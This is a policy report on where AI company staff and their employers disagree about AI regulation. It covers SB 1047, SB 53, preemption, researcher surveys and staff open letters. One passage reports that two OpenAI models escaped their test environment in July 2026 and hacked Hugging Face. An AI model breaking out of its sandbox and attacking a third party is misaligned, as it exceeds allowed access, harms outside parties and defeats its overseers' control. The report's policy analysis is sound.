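# Where AI Company Staff and Their Employers Disagree on AI Regulation

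## What counts as a gap, and what the companies have said

On August 21, 2024, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, sent a letter opposing SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, to the state senator who wrote it. Within weeks, some OpenAI employees had publicly supported the bill.

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, develop the most capable general-purpose models. Their staff have sometimes backed rules that the companies fought, or asked for stricter rules than the companies would accept. Lawmakers are interested in these disagreements because outsiders can inspect very little of what happens inside the companies. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) opened its June analysis of SB 1047 with a passage from an open letter by current and former AI company employees.

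Such disagreements are easy to misjudge because the companies' positions keep changing. In 2024 OpenAI argued that states should leave frontier AI safety to the federal government. By September 2026 it was endorsing state bills on the subject. An employee whose views stayed the same could have disagreed with the company in 2024 and agreed with it two years later.

### What a gap is

A gap is a difference between staff views and the company position on the same policy at the same time. The company position is what a company says or lobbies for in its own name, through letters to legislators, testimony, filings or official posts. A staff view is an opinion that a current employee gives in a personal capacity.

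A gap exists only when staff and their employer disagree about the same policy at the same time. An employee who tells a survey that governments should regulate AI more has not contradicted an employer that opposes one state bill, since the employer may also want regulation, but from another government or in another form. Timing matters even within a single year. Legislators substantially rewrote SB 1047 in August 2024, so an objection Meta raised in June and a staff letter from September concern different versions of the bill.

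In this report, a gap is a difference between the views of a company's current staff and those of the company itself. People often describe three other comparisons as splits between AI workers and their bosses, but this report doesn't count those as gaps.

Disagreement between a company and its former staff is a separate comparison. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, who had quit a research job at OpenAI earlier in 2024, supported SB 1047, partly for its whistleblower protections. Two former OpenAI researchers wrote a letter criticizing the company's opposition to the bill, according to DailyAI's *Whistleblowers criticize OpenAI's opposition to AI safety bill* (2024). Former staff can often speak more freely, but some left because they disagreed with the company, and their opinions are a poor guide to what current staff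 think.

An executive's personal politics can also differ from the company's position. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has given money to Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections) that campaigns against state AI rules, while OpenAI itself has endorsed several of them. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* describes the money as Brockman's, not the company's. Stan (2026), in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, sees less of a contradiction because, on that reading, the wish to influence who writes the rules stays constant. A company president is also an odd example of "staff", since he has far more say over the official position than an ordinary employee.

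The last comparison is between a company's public statements and its lobbying. Some lobbying goes through trade associations. The California Chamber of Commerce (2024) led a coalition that asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto SB 1047, objecting to its liability risks and shutdown requirements. The trade groups TechNet and the Chamber of Progress had also opposed the bill. Opposition from a trade group does not show what any one member company wanted. Other lobbying happens in private. When a successor bill came up in 2025, investors and trade groups made their case mostly in the sponsor's office and less in public op-eds, according to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*. This makes gaps harder to count, because an employee may agree with everything the company says in public but unknowingly disagree with what its lobbyists are asking for.

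Much of the evidence about AI workers' opinions comes from researchers, but these companies also employ product engineers, salespeople, lawyers and policy specialists, whose opinions may differ. The official letters tend to come from policy staff and management. OpenAI's chief strategy officer signed its letter on SB 1047, a deputy chief privacy officer signed Meta's, and Anthropic's first letter came from its state and local policy lead.

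A gap also does not show who is right. A safety researcher may know much more than a lobbyist about what a model can do, but much less about whether a state agency could write workable rules for it. In a letter to Newsom about SB 1047, Anthropic (2024) wrote that experts disagree partly because the speed of AI progress creates a real dilemma: it means rules are needed soon, but it also leaves the methods for controlling AI's risks unsettled.

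### The record in brief

| Date | Company | Policy | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Meta | SB 1047 | Objects to untested standards and burdens on open-source AI |
| July 23, 2024 | Anthropic | SB 1047 | Will support it only if legislators amend it |
| By August 2024 | Google | SB 1047 | Objects that it would drive AI development from California |
| August 21, 2024 | OpenAI | SB 1047 | Opposes it; wants federal rules |
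| August 21, 2024 | Anthropic | SB 1047, amended | Benefits probably exceed costs, but unsure |
| March 2025 | OpenAI | Preemption | Wants relief from state frontier rules for companies that cooperate with federal testing |
| August 2025 | OpenAI | California policy before SB 53 became law | Wants federal or EU commitments to count as compliance |
| September 2025 | Anthropic | SB 53 | Endorses it |
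| May 2026 | OpenAI | Illinois audit requirement | Endorses it |
| June 2026 | Anthropic | Pausing development | Calls for a coordinated mechanism |
| August 21, 2026 | OpenAI | SB 53 | Asks California to strengthen it |
| September 9, 2026 | OpenAI | Federal and state rules | Wants mandatory federal rules; endorses four more California bills |
| November 30, 2026 | OpenAI's Altman and Brockman | Limits on AI capability | Propose that labs agree on them |

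### SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The version the Assembly committee analyzed in June covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost over $100 million to train, plus some models built on them. Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to write a safety and security protocol, guard the model against theft and misuse, and be able to shut it down completely. The bill would have banned releasing a model if there was an unreasonable risk of a "critical harm", roughly meaning mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from certain kinds of attack or autonomous conduct.

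The California Legislature's *SB 1047* required developers to report a safety incident within 72 hours. The attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10 percent of a model's development cost for a first violation and up to 30 percent for later ones. Employers could not prevent employees from reporting a suspected violation to the attorney general or retaliate against them for doing so. The June version of the bill required outside audits starting in 2028. A later version moved the start to 2026 and made the audits annual.

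The legislature passed the bill, and Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. In his veto message, he pointed out that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies (Office of the Governor of California, 2024). His main objection, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), was that a law aimed only at large and expensive models could give the public a false sense of security.

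The four companies raised different objections. Meta's were largely technical. It argued in a June letter, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*, that the bill required safety testing for which no benchmarks existed. It also argued that developers would stop releasing models openly if the law held them responsible for what other people did with the code. Meta had a direct stake in this, since its openly released Llama model had by then passed 300 million downloads. Google predicted in a letter quoted by The Markup that California would become "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions for AI development and deployment."

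In response to some of these objections, the committee's analysts wrote that the risk assessments broadly matched national and international guidelines and procedures that developers already claimed to follow, and that the shutdown duty applied only to models the developer still controlled. The first point is fair but does not fully answer Meta's objection. Following a voluntary procedure is easier than proving to a court that it was good enough, and even Anthropic, which was friendlier to the bill, thought the science was too immature for the state to prescribe tests.

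In its letter to Wiener, OpenAI (2024) made a different argument. It said it supported the intent behind some of the provisions, including the focus on developing frontier AI safely, but objected to California doing the regulating. It wrote that chemical, biological and nuclear risks are national security matters, and that the expertise for them is in federal agencies. It argued that states competing for the same few experts would spread them too thin, that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation, and that the bill could push engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. The company listed three federal bills it supported and suggested that states limit themselves to narrower problems such as hiring bias and deepfakes.

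Wiener replied that the letter did not criticize a single provision of the bill, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). That slightly overstates it, since OpenAI did single out the safety protocols, the attorney general's powers and the proposed state board. But it objected to a state supervising them and hardly at all to what they required of developers. The OpenAI employees who backed SB 1047 disagreed with their employer about whether the bill should become law, but not necessarily about whether companies should have safety protocols, or even about whether Congress would be the better place to require them.

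Anthropic set out its position in two letters. In July, Anthropic (2024) told the Assembly Appropriations Committee that it did not support the bill as written but would if legislators made all of its proposed changes. The bill would have let the state sue a developer over an inadequate safety protocol before any harm had occurred. Anthropic wanted to replace this "pre-harm enforcement" with deterrence. Companies would choose what went into their protocols, publish them, and face penalties for lying about them. If a catastrophe then happened, a court would consider the quality of the protocol in deciding whether the company had taken reasonable care.

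Anthropic also asked the legislature to drop a proposed regulator, the Frontier Model Division, to delete customer-identification rules for cloud providers, and to extend the deadline for reporting incidents from 72 hours to 15 days. It wanted to limit whistleblower protection for staff who go to the government to reports of false statements about a company's safety protocol or failures to follow it, and to exclude contractors. The company feared that broader language would encourage spurious complaints that leaked trade secrets. An employee worried about a danger that the protocol did not cover would have had less protection under Anthropic's wording than under Wiener's.

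Legislators removed the new division and cut back pre-harm enforcement, but kept the reporting deadline, the cloud rules and much of the whistleblower language. Anthropic judged the result about halfway between its proposal and the original bill. On August 21, the same day OpenAI sent its opposition letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", though he said the company was not certain of this. Amodei praised the requirement that companies be honest about their safety plans, but worried about the attorney general's remaining power to act before any harm. Astral Codex Ten, a blog sympathetic to the bill, later wrote that Anthropic "ultimately came out in support." Amodei's letter was more guarded, and an Anthropic employee who wanted Newsom to sign was asking for somewhat more than the company had.

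### SB 53, the RAISE Act and preemption

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom convened a working group of experts to propose a framework for frontier models (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). Exactly one year after the veto, he approved Wiener's next bill, *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025).

SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, is mainly a disclosure law. It requires AI companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, such as help with making biological weapons or a model evading human control. According to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), companies generally have 15 days to report an incident that causes injury or damage, the same period Anthropic asked for in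 2024. They have 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law also protects whistleblowers but, unlike SB 1047, does not require outside audits.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on September 8, 2025, three weeks before Newsom signed it. OpenAI's record on the law is less clear. In an August 2025 letter, OpenAI asked Newsom to treat a frontier developer as compliant with state requirements if it had a safety agreement with a federal agency or had signed a parallel framework such as the European Union's AI Code of Practice, which OpenAI had signed. It also argued that compliance costs would fall hardest on start-ups, although the main duties in the final law fall on companies with very large revenues. Quiroz-Gutierrez writes that OpenAI lobbied against the legislation that year. Yet in September 2026 its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, listed SB 53 among the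 laws that OpenAI "has supported". His statement fits the company's position in 2026, but the letter to Newsom is the right comparison for a staff view from August 2025.

New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act. Newsio (2025) described the bill's main duties as publishing safety and risk protocols and disclosing serious incidents. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), the enacted version takes effect on January 1, 2027 and applies to large frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation. OpenAI now says it supports this law too. Curi's *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* (2026) reports that OpenAI "successfully influenced" both the California and New York laws. A company may therefore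 endorse a law after helping to shape it, and that endorsement could hide a gap with staff who preferred an earlier draft.

Preemption, in which a federal law or rule overrides state laws on the same subject, was the underlying issue in these fights. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House for a form of it that would protect companies from state rules on frontier model security if they voluntarily let the federal AI Safety Institute review their models. Lehane told a reporter, in Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Asks White House to Shield AI From State Rules* (2025), that escaping "the state stuff" should be part of the incentive to cooperate. Fortune (2025) reported 741 pending state AI bills, which helps explain why the industry feared a patchwork. It also noted that the proposed federal framework would not set rules, so companies would have swapped binding state requirements for voluntary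 review.

Anthropic had considered the same trade-off in its August 2024 letter and leaned more toward state regulation. Amodei wrote that national security risks might in theory belong with the federal government, but that Congress seemed unlikely to act in time. OpenAI continued to warn about inconsistent state rules even when it supported a state bill. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* reports that OpenAI representative Caitlin Niedermeyer testified for an Illinois measure and also called for a unified federal framework. The bill would have lapsed if Congress passed overlapping legislation.

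### What changed in 2026

With Congress stalled, OpenAI began working through the states. Lehane calls this "reverse federalism": if enough large states pass similar laws, they create a national standard in practice, which Congress can later adopt. In May the company endorsed Illinois's plan for mandatory third-party audits, which went beyond the California and New York laws. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 1047, said he was pleasantly surprised, according to Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* (2026).

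The support had limits. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, published on July 15, Lehane (2026) named three elements that state laws should share: a public safety framework, incident reporting and independent audits. He warned against "policy creep" beyond them. He also wrote that states should not manage major national security risks or conduct highly technical reviews. OpenAI had made much the same argument against SB 1047.

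In July, two OpenAI models escaped their test environment during testing and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California's rules did not require OpenAI to disclose the incident, but it did so voluntarily. On August 21, the company asked California to extend SB 53 to models that developers have not yet finished training or testing. Companies would then have to monitor these models for serious incidents. *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026) quotes OpenAI's narrow definition of such incidents as conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. OpenAI also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

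Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the extra costs could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors. He also thought the safeguards might be necessary, and both can be true. SB 53's revenue threshold currently exempts small developers from its main requirements, so the worry about competition depends on California later extending them to more companies.

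OpenAI went further on September 9. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) asked Congress for mandatory national safety rules for the few laboratories building the most capable systems, including common testing, independent assessment and incident reporting. He also endorsed four California bills, including one to set standards for AI auditors and another to designate organizations qualified to assess AI risks, although OpenAI still preferred federal assessment requirements. He acknowledged that the company had not previously endorsed some of these bills and had changed its mind because of the recent jump in AI capabilities. He wrote that states should keep strengthening their standards until Congress acted, whereas in March 2025 he had wanted a way around state rules.

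Alex Bores, the New York assemblymember who sponsored the RAISE Act, was skeptical. He wrote on X in early September that technology companies have a long history of saying one thing and paying lobbyists and trade associations to do the opposite. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat mandatory third-party audits in several states, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, which named only Massachusetts. In its reply in that article, OpenAI did not address audits but said it was working on safeguards that governments had yet to require, such as a policy for publicly reporting serious AI incidents.

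Lehane's post of September 9 doesn't mention Bores, but it comes nearer to an answer. He says OpenAI has supported independent audits in the Massachusetts legislation. Both accounts could be true if the company fought one version of the requirement and accepted another, but Lehane doesn't say when OpenAI gave its support, and Axios cites no specific bill text or lobbying record for the charge. Bores was not a neutral observer either, since Leading the Future had announced in November 2025 that it would target his campaign for Congress. OpenAI's public support for audits in 2026 is well documented, but what its lobbyists did about them is disputed, and lobbying disclosures and written testimony from Massachusetts would be better evidence than either man's word.

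By then the argument had moved beyond disclosure and audits to whether companies should slow down. In June 2026 Anthropic called for a coordinated mechanism to pause AI development, and some companies endorsed Pacing the Frontier, a July 28 staff statement asking the US government to help develop tools for pacing AI development. On September 3, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) asked the laboratories to negotiate a pacing agreement that third parties could verify. The legislators presented the agreement as an addition to government action, because AI development might move faster than the law.

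On November 30 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on evolving limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026), they suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, and said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. Lehane's September request, by contrast, was for federal law. Neither proposal included capability limits imposed by Congress, so an employee who wants those could welcome both and still want more.

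## Surveys and interviews of AI researchers

Companies state their positions in letters and testimony, but most employees never publish an opinion on an AI bill, so finding out what they think requires surveys or interviews. Researchers who have done these have mostly studied the AI field as a whole, and heard from far more academics than employees of OpenAI or Anthropic.

### Interviews with frontier company researchers

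For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier AI companies, four had previously worked at one, and nine were academics. The other five came from big technology companies, a startup and nonprofits. The interviews covered the automation of AI research and the possibility of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems build successively better AI systems until the process no longer needs people.

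Twenty of the 25 researchers named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. Those at frontier companies tended to think it was closer than academics did. They mostly saw a clear path to it through gradual improvement of existing methods, while academics more often expected major obstacles that would require conceptual breakthroughs.

The interviewees gave several explanations for this. A former frontier company researcher said that people inside the labs had seen earlier objections proved wrong. A professor called skepticism part of academic culture, and a PhD student said that anyone who raised these ideas at a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Others said that believers tend to leave academia for the labs, and that companies that depend on investors have an incentive to exaggerate what their systems can do. Self-selection and incentives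 could make frontier staff expect faster progress even if they knew no more than academics.

That divide is between companies and universities. The interviews suggest some agreement between staff and their own leaders. One frontier company researcher said leaders talked openly about the dangers of self-improving AI and encouraged staff to think about them. Participants also generally reported that their colleagues and organizations saw the risks as they did. This is weak evidence, since employees who disagree with the prevailing view may not tell their colleagues. Employees can also share an executive's fears but want different laws.

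On policy, Field and colleagues asked about "red lines", limits that should trigger a big response from developers or governments if crossed. One optional question was about a treaty barring AI systems from autonomously copying or improving themselves. Participants disagreed on whether red lines were a good idea, and even supporters saw problems. "Autonomous self-improvement" is too vague to measure, but a precise benchmark score may have little to do with the danger. A frontier company researcher called verification "a nightmare", and some participants thought enforcement would require unjustifiable surveillance. Timing was also a problem, since setting a red line too early could block useful work and setting it too late would be useless.

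Several of the skeptics preferred transparency because they were so unsure how AI would develop. One researcher at a frontier company thought AI might pass a threshold set today without much happening, and a ban would then have stopped progress for nothing. Reporting rules let governments watch what happens and decide later. Participants suggested mandatory reports on how far companies have automated their research, more visibility into models that companies use only internally, and meaningful human oversight. Internal use mattered to them because many expected companies to keep their best research models to themselves.

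There is still a case for red lines, which a former researcher at a frontier company described as "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". A fixed rule is crude, but everyone can see what it is. It also commits a government to act, whereas a report has no effect unless someone responds to it.

Field and colleagues write in their abstract that almost all of their 25 participants favored transparency measures. In their results, they count only five who clearly preferred transparency to rigid thresholds, often without having been asked about it directly. Both statements can be true, since a person can favor both reporting rules and red lines. But the claim that researchers prefer transparency to red lines rests on only those five participants.

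The sample was also unusual. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, and about 14 percent agreed to take part. They found seven participants through papers on topics such as recursive self-improvement, eight through conference workshops, and ten through recommendations and professional connections. They looked for contrarians, which helps balance the sample, but nearly everyone they approached had some prior interest in the subject. One author developed the themes alone, and Claude, Anthropic's AI model, sorted the transcripts into the categories used in the study's charts.

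The interviews took place while California was deciding on SB 53, a bill much closer to the participants' transparency proposals than to a red line. They are a poor basis for comparing staff views with the positions that OpenAI and Anthropic were taking at the time, because the questions did not mention SB 53 and Field and colleagues withheld the names of participants' employers. Even with those names, seven current employees spread over as many as five companies would be too few to characterize any one company.

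### Three surveys from 2024

Three larger surveys took place in the summer and autumn of 2024 or shortly before. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) reports what AI researchers and the US public think about AI that might have feelings or perceptions of its own. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports a broader pair of surveys for Pew Research Center, a US polling organization. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), from University College London, has the largest sample of the three.

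| Survey | Dates in 2024 | Sampling frame | Researchers or experts analyzed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dreksler and colleagues | May | Authors at five leading AI conferences and one journal in 2022 | 582, or 6.2% of the 9,407 who received the invitation |
| O'Donovan and colleagues | June to July | Authors of AI papers posted on the preprint site arXiv from 2020 to early 2024 | 4,260, or 4.3% of the 99,516 invited |
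| McClain and colleagues | August to October | US-based authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences in 2023 and 2024 | 1,013 |

Two of the reported response rates are easy to misread. O'Donovan and colleagues report a rate of 7.6 percent, but that counts everyone who started the survey, including people who gave up or whose answers the team did not use. Pew Research Center reports a rate of 91 percent, but that covers its standing panel of ordinary US adults and not the AI experts it surveyed.

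Dreksler and colleagues asked the most direct question about regulation, but on a narrow subject. They asked whether governments should pass regulation now on developing and deploying AI systems "with subjective experience", meaning that there is something it feels like to be such a system. Among researchers, 41 percent agreed and 40 percent disagreed. Their average answer, on a scale from −2 to 2, was −0.09, which is statistically indistinguishable from neutral. Among the public, 66 percent agreed.

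A researcher could oppose that rule simply because conscious AI seems far off. The typical researcher saw a 1 percent chance that such a system already existed. Someone with that view might still want safety audits for the models that do exist, so the result doesn't show what researchers think of SB 1047. One strength of the survey is that its invitation mentioned AI but not the specific topic, so people with strong feelings about machine consciousness had no special reason to reply.

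McClain and colleagues asked AI experts and the public whether they were more concerned that the US government would go too far in regulating the use of AI or that it would "not go far enough". Fifty-six percent of the experts were more concerned that it would not go far enough and 21 percent were unsure, so at most 23 percent worried more about it going too far. The public's answers were similar.

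These experts replied between mid-August and the end of October, a period that covers OpenAI's letter against SB 1047, the bill's passage and its veto. However, the question concerned the US government, and the answers don't measure staff opinion on this state bill. OpenAI was arguing for federal rules in those months, so an OpenAI employee who feared that the federal government would do too little could have agreed completely with the company's letter.

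In the Pew Research Center survey's chapter on regulation, *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI*, 60 percent of experts at colleges and universities had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39 percent of experts at private companies. The two groups were closer on government. Among the academics, 56 percent had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI effectively, compared with 48 percent of the company experts. The chapter does not break down answers about too much or too little regulation by workplace.

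Industry experts trusted companies more than academics did, but a substantial minority, 39 percent, still didn't trust them. The question covered US companies in general, so these people don't necessarily distrust their own employer. Someone at a careful company may well have been thinking of its competitors. People who distrust companies also may not support a particular law, especially if they doubt that the government can regulate well.

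In O'Donovan and colleagues' survey, two thirds of respondents agreed that the creators of AI systems should be accountable for what those systems do. On training data, 47 percent of academic researchers and 43 percent of industry researchers said AI companies should need explicit permission from creators before using their text or images, a difference that was not statistically significant. About a quarter of all respondents would let companies train on anything publicly available.

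The training-data question is the closest any of these surveys comes to asking about a concrete rule and comparing industry researchers with others, and answers hardly differed by workplace. Attitudes differed more, with researchers at firms more likely to think that the public worries too much about AI's risks. But a "firm" in this survey could be any company, in any of 92 countries, whose employees had posted an AI paper.

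### How wording changes support for "regulation"

Dreksler and colleagues asked about several policies, so their results can show how much the answer depends on the question. They showed each person seven randomly chosen statements out of 14, so about half the sample answered each one.

| Statement about AI systems with subjective experience | Researchers who agreed | Public who agreed |
|---|---|---|
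| Developers should adopt safeguards now | 68% | 85% |
| Governments should regulate now | 41% | 66% |
| Governments should regulate only once such systems exist or soon will | 38% | 40% |
| Governments should discourage their development | 24% | 41% |
| Governments should ban them | 15% | 31% |
| Governments should never regulate them | 11% | 13% |

Supporters and opponents of regulation could both cite accurate figures from the same researchers in the same month. A supporter could report that 78 percent rejected never regulating, while an opponent could report that only 41 percent wanted regulation now, or that 66 percent rejected a ban. For comparisons with company positions, the large gap between support for safeguards by developers and support for regulation by governments matters most, because a company can support the first and lobby against the second.

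Responses to open questions can also be grouped into categories that mix opposing views. When O'Donovan and colleagues asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", about 4 percent of replies fell under regulation. That category combined people who feared too little regulation, too much of it and badly designed rules, so the figure doesn't show how many respondents supported or opposed regulation.

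The same survey will often look inconsistent with the interviews. Only 3 percent of its respondents named existential risk as their main worry, whereas 20 of Field and colleagues' 25 participants put automated AI research among the most severe and urgent risks. Some of this difference may be a real change between mid-2024 and late 2025. But the survey team asked thousands of researchers for their single greatest worry, while Field and colleagues spent most of an hour discussing one danger with people who mostly had an interest in it.

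### Why these samples cannot measure a gap at one company

Surveys that sample conference and paper authors do not reach a representative group of any one company's employees, so they cannot show whether staff at OpenAI, for example, disagree with their employer on regulation.

Lists of published AI researchers leave out most AI company staff. Few employees outside research publish AI papers, and researchers whose work the company keeps secret can't. The lists also go out of date. Dreksler and colleagues contacted people in 2024 who had published in 2022, and some would have changed employers in between. O'Donovan and colleagues expect access to get worse as AI research moves into companies with an interest in secrecy.

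Only 94 of the researchers in Dreksler and colleagues' sample worked in industry. Since each statement went to about half of the respondents, roughly 47 of them would have answered the question about regulating now. They worked at many different companies. If ten of the 47 had worked at Google, one person changing their answer would have moved Google's result by ten percentage points.

Dreksler and colleagues removed professional information from the researcher data they plan to share, so nobody else will be able to use the shared file to compare employers. They did this to protect respondents' anonymity, which is reasonable because coworkers might easily identify one of a handful of respondents at a known lab.

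The largest gap in the evidence is that none of these studies drew its sample from a staff list at a named frontier company. Without such a list, nobody can tell what share of a company's employees had the chance to answer, or whether those who answered resemble the rest. Dreksler and colleagues recommend that future surveys look specifically at researchers developing frontier systems.

### What a low response rate leaves open

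Even with a complete staff list, some people would not reply. Simple arithmetic shows how much their silence could hide.

Suppose a company surveys all of its employees. Call the response rate *r* and the share of respondents who support a policy *s*. Known supporters then make up *rs* of the staff, and people who didn't reply make up 1 − *r*. If none of the silent employees support the policy, total support is just *rs*. If all of them do, it is *rs* + 1 − *r*. True support must lie somewhere between the two:

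*rs* ≤ true support ≤ *rs* + 1 − *r*

If 200 of a company's 1,000 employees reply to a survey and 140 of them say they support a bill, the response rate is 20 percent and support among respondents is 70 percent. The other 800 employees could all oppose the bill or all support it, so true support is between 140 and 940 employees, or 14 to 94 percent.

The width of the range is always 1 − *r*, here 80 percentage points, regardless of the company's size or the respondents' answers. A survey with a response rate below 50 percent therefore can never prove majority support by itself, even if every respondent is in favor. If 70 percent of respondents are in favor, the response rate would have to exceed 71 percent. An open letter is the extreme case because every signer supports it, so the lower bound is the signature rate.

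The bounds are almost useless for the 2024 surveys. Dreksler and colleagues found 41 percent support for regulating now, but support among all the researchers who received the invitation could be anywhere from about 3 to 96 percent. Two thirds of O'Donovan and colleagues' respondents would hold AI creators responsible, but the share among everyone invited could be anywhere from 3 to 99 percent. These ranges account only for missing replies, not for an invitation list that contained the wrong people.

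An older survey had a much higher response rate. Schuett and colleagues' *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023) drew replies from 51 of the 92 experts invited from AI labs, universities and civil society groups. Ninety-eight percent of respondents agreed that labs should commission third-party audits of their models. Even if no one who failed to reply agreed, that is at least 54 percent of the people invited. But the organizers chose whom to invite, and they asked what labs should do, not what the law should require of them.

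Nobody seriously believes that all 800 silent employees in the example think alike. A narrower range needs some assumption about them, and different assumptions give very different results:

| Assumption about the 800 who did not reply | True support |
|---|---|
| None | 14–94% |
| Their support is within 20 points of the respondents' 70% | 54–86% |
| They are no more supportive than respondents | 14–70% |
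| They are at least as supportive as respondents | 70–94% |
| They are exactly as supportive as respondents | 70% |

News reports that present a survey's headline percentage as the opinion of a whole group rely on the last assumption, usually without stating it. That assumption is hard to defend when only a small fraction replied. O'Donovan and colleagues acknowledge that people interested in answering such questions are unlikely to represent AI researchers perfectly.

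The direction of the error is less obvious. Employees who care a lot about AI safety may be the most likely to fill in a survey about it, in which case the majority who don't respond are less supportive. But if the employer is fighting the bill, supporters may not respond for fear that managers will see their answers, and the survey would then understate support. An anonymous survey run by outsiders should reduce that fear, so the best assumption about nonrespondents depends on who runs the survey and what employees believe will happen to their answers.

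Knowing who replied can also help correct the estimate. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 employees work on safety, 80 of them reply, and 72 of those are in favor. Of the 900 other employees, 120 reply and 68 are in favor. The raw result is still 140 out of 200, or 70 percent, but safety staff make up 40 percent of the replies and only 10 percent of the company. Weighting each group by its share of the company lowers the estimate to 60 percent.

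That correction assumes that the nonrespondents in each group think like the respondents, which could also be wrong. A more practical approach is to calculate how different the nonrespondents would have to be to overturn the result. In the raw example, most of the company supports the bill as long as more than 45 percent of the nonrespondents do. Someone who knows the company may be able to judge whether that is plausible, and a short follow-up with a random sample of nonrespondents would give a better answer.

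## Open letters that opposed the employer's position

Unlike the surveys of AI researchers, an open letter can show where named employees of named companies stand on a particular policy. On September 9, 2024, more than a hundred current and former AI company employees asked Governor Newsom to sign SB 1047.

### The staff letter on SB 1047

The signers warned that the most powerful models "may soon pose severe risks", such as wider access to biological weapons and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. According to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill*, they wrote that it was "feasible and appropriate" for frontier AI companies to test whether their models could cause severe harm and to put reasonable safeguards in place. Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill* reports that they called the bill "a meaningful step forward".

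The claim that testing was feasible was probably the most useful part of the letter for Newsom, because people who build and test models have a better idea than most of whether companies can check for biological weapons risks. Meta had complained that no benchmarks existed for the testing the bill required, but three of its employees were among the signers who called such testing feasible. Both Meta and the signers could be right, since a company may be able to run useful tests long before the field agrees on a standard one. The signers' argument was a weaker answer to OpenAI, because OpenAI mainly objected to a state making the rules.

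Most of the best-known signers were not opposing their own employer. Geoffrey Hinton, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honor, signed as a former Google researcher. Jan Leike had left OpenAI, where he co-led the team for controlling AI systems smarter than people. Chris Olah was a co-founder of Anthropic, which had told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Rob Keele was head of legal at xAI, whose founder, Elon Musk, supported the bill.

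Tech.co put the total at 113 signatories and cited a San Francisco Standard count of 37 whose employers opposed SB 1047: 19 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and three at Meta. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) also lists Google, OpenAI and Meta among the companies that mobilized against the bill.

By the Standard's count, 37 of the 113 signers (33 percent) contradicted a current employer. The other 76 were former employees, people at companies that did not oppose the bill, or people who withheld their names. The true number could be somewhat higher than 37, because some of the anonymous signers may have worked at one of the three companies that opposed the bill. Tech.co opened its article by reporting that more than one hundred AI workers had "gone up against their employers", about three times the Standard's count.

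Axios reported "around 120" signers instead of 113 and did not explain the difference. It may have rounded, or counted at another time while people were still adding their names. The list does seem to have grown. On September 29, the day of the veto, the bill's sponsors claimed the support of "120+ employees at frontier AI companies" in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, 2024). They had dropped the words "current and former", which matter more than the difference between 113 and 120. Even if all the later signers worked at companies opposing the bill, they would add only a handful to the 37.

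### The letter from Saunders and Kokotajlo

The same press release offered journalists interviews with three people from AI companies, all former OpenAI employees. One was William Saunders, who had led work there on interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo had written to Newsom and the leaders of both houses of the legislature on August 22, the day after OpenAI sent its letter opposing SB 1047.

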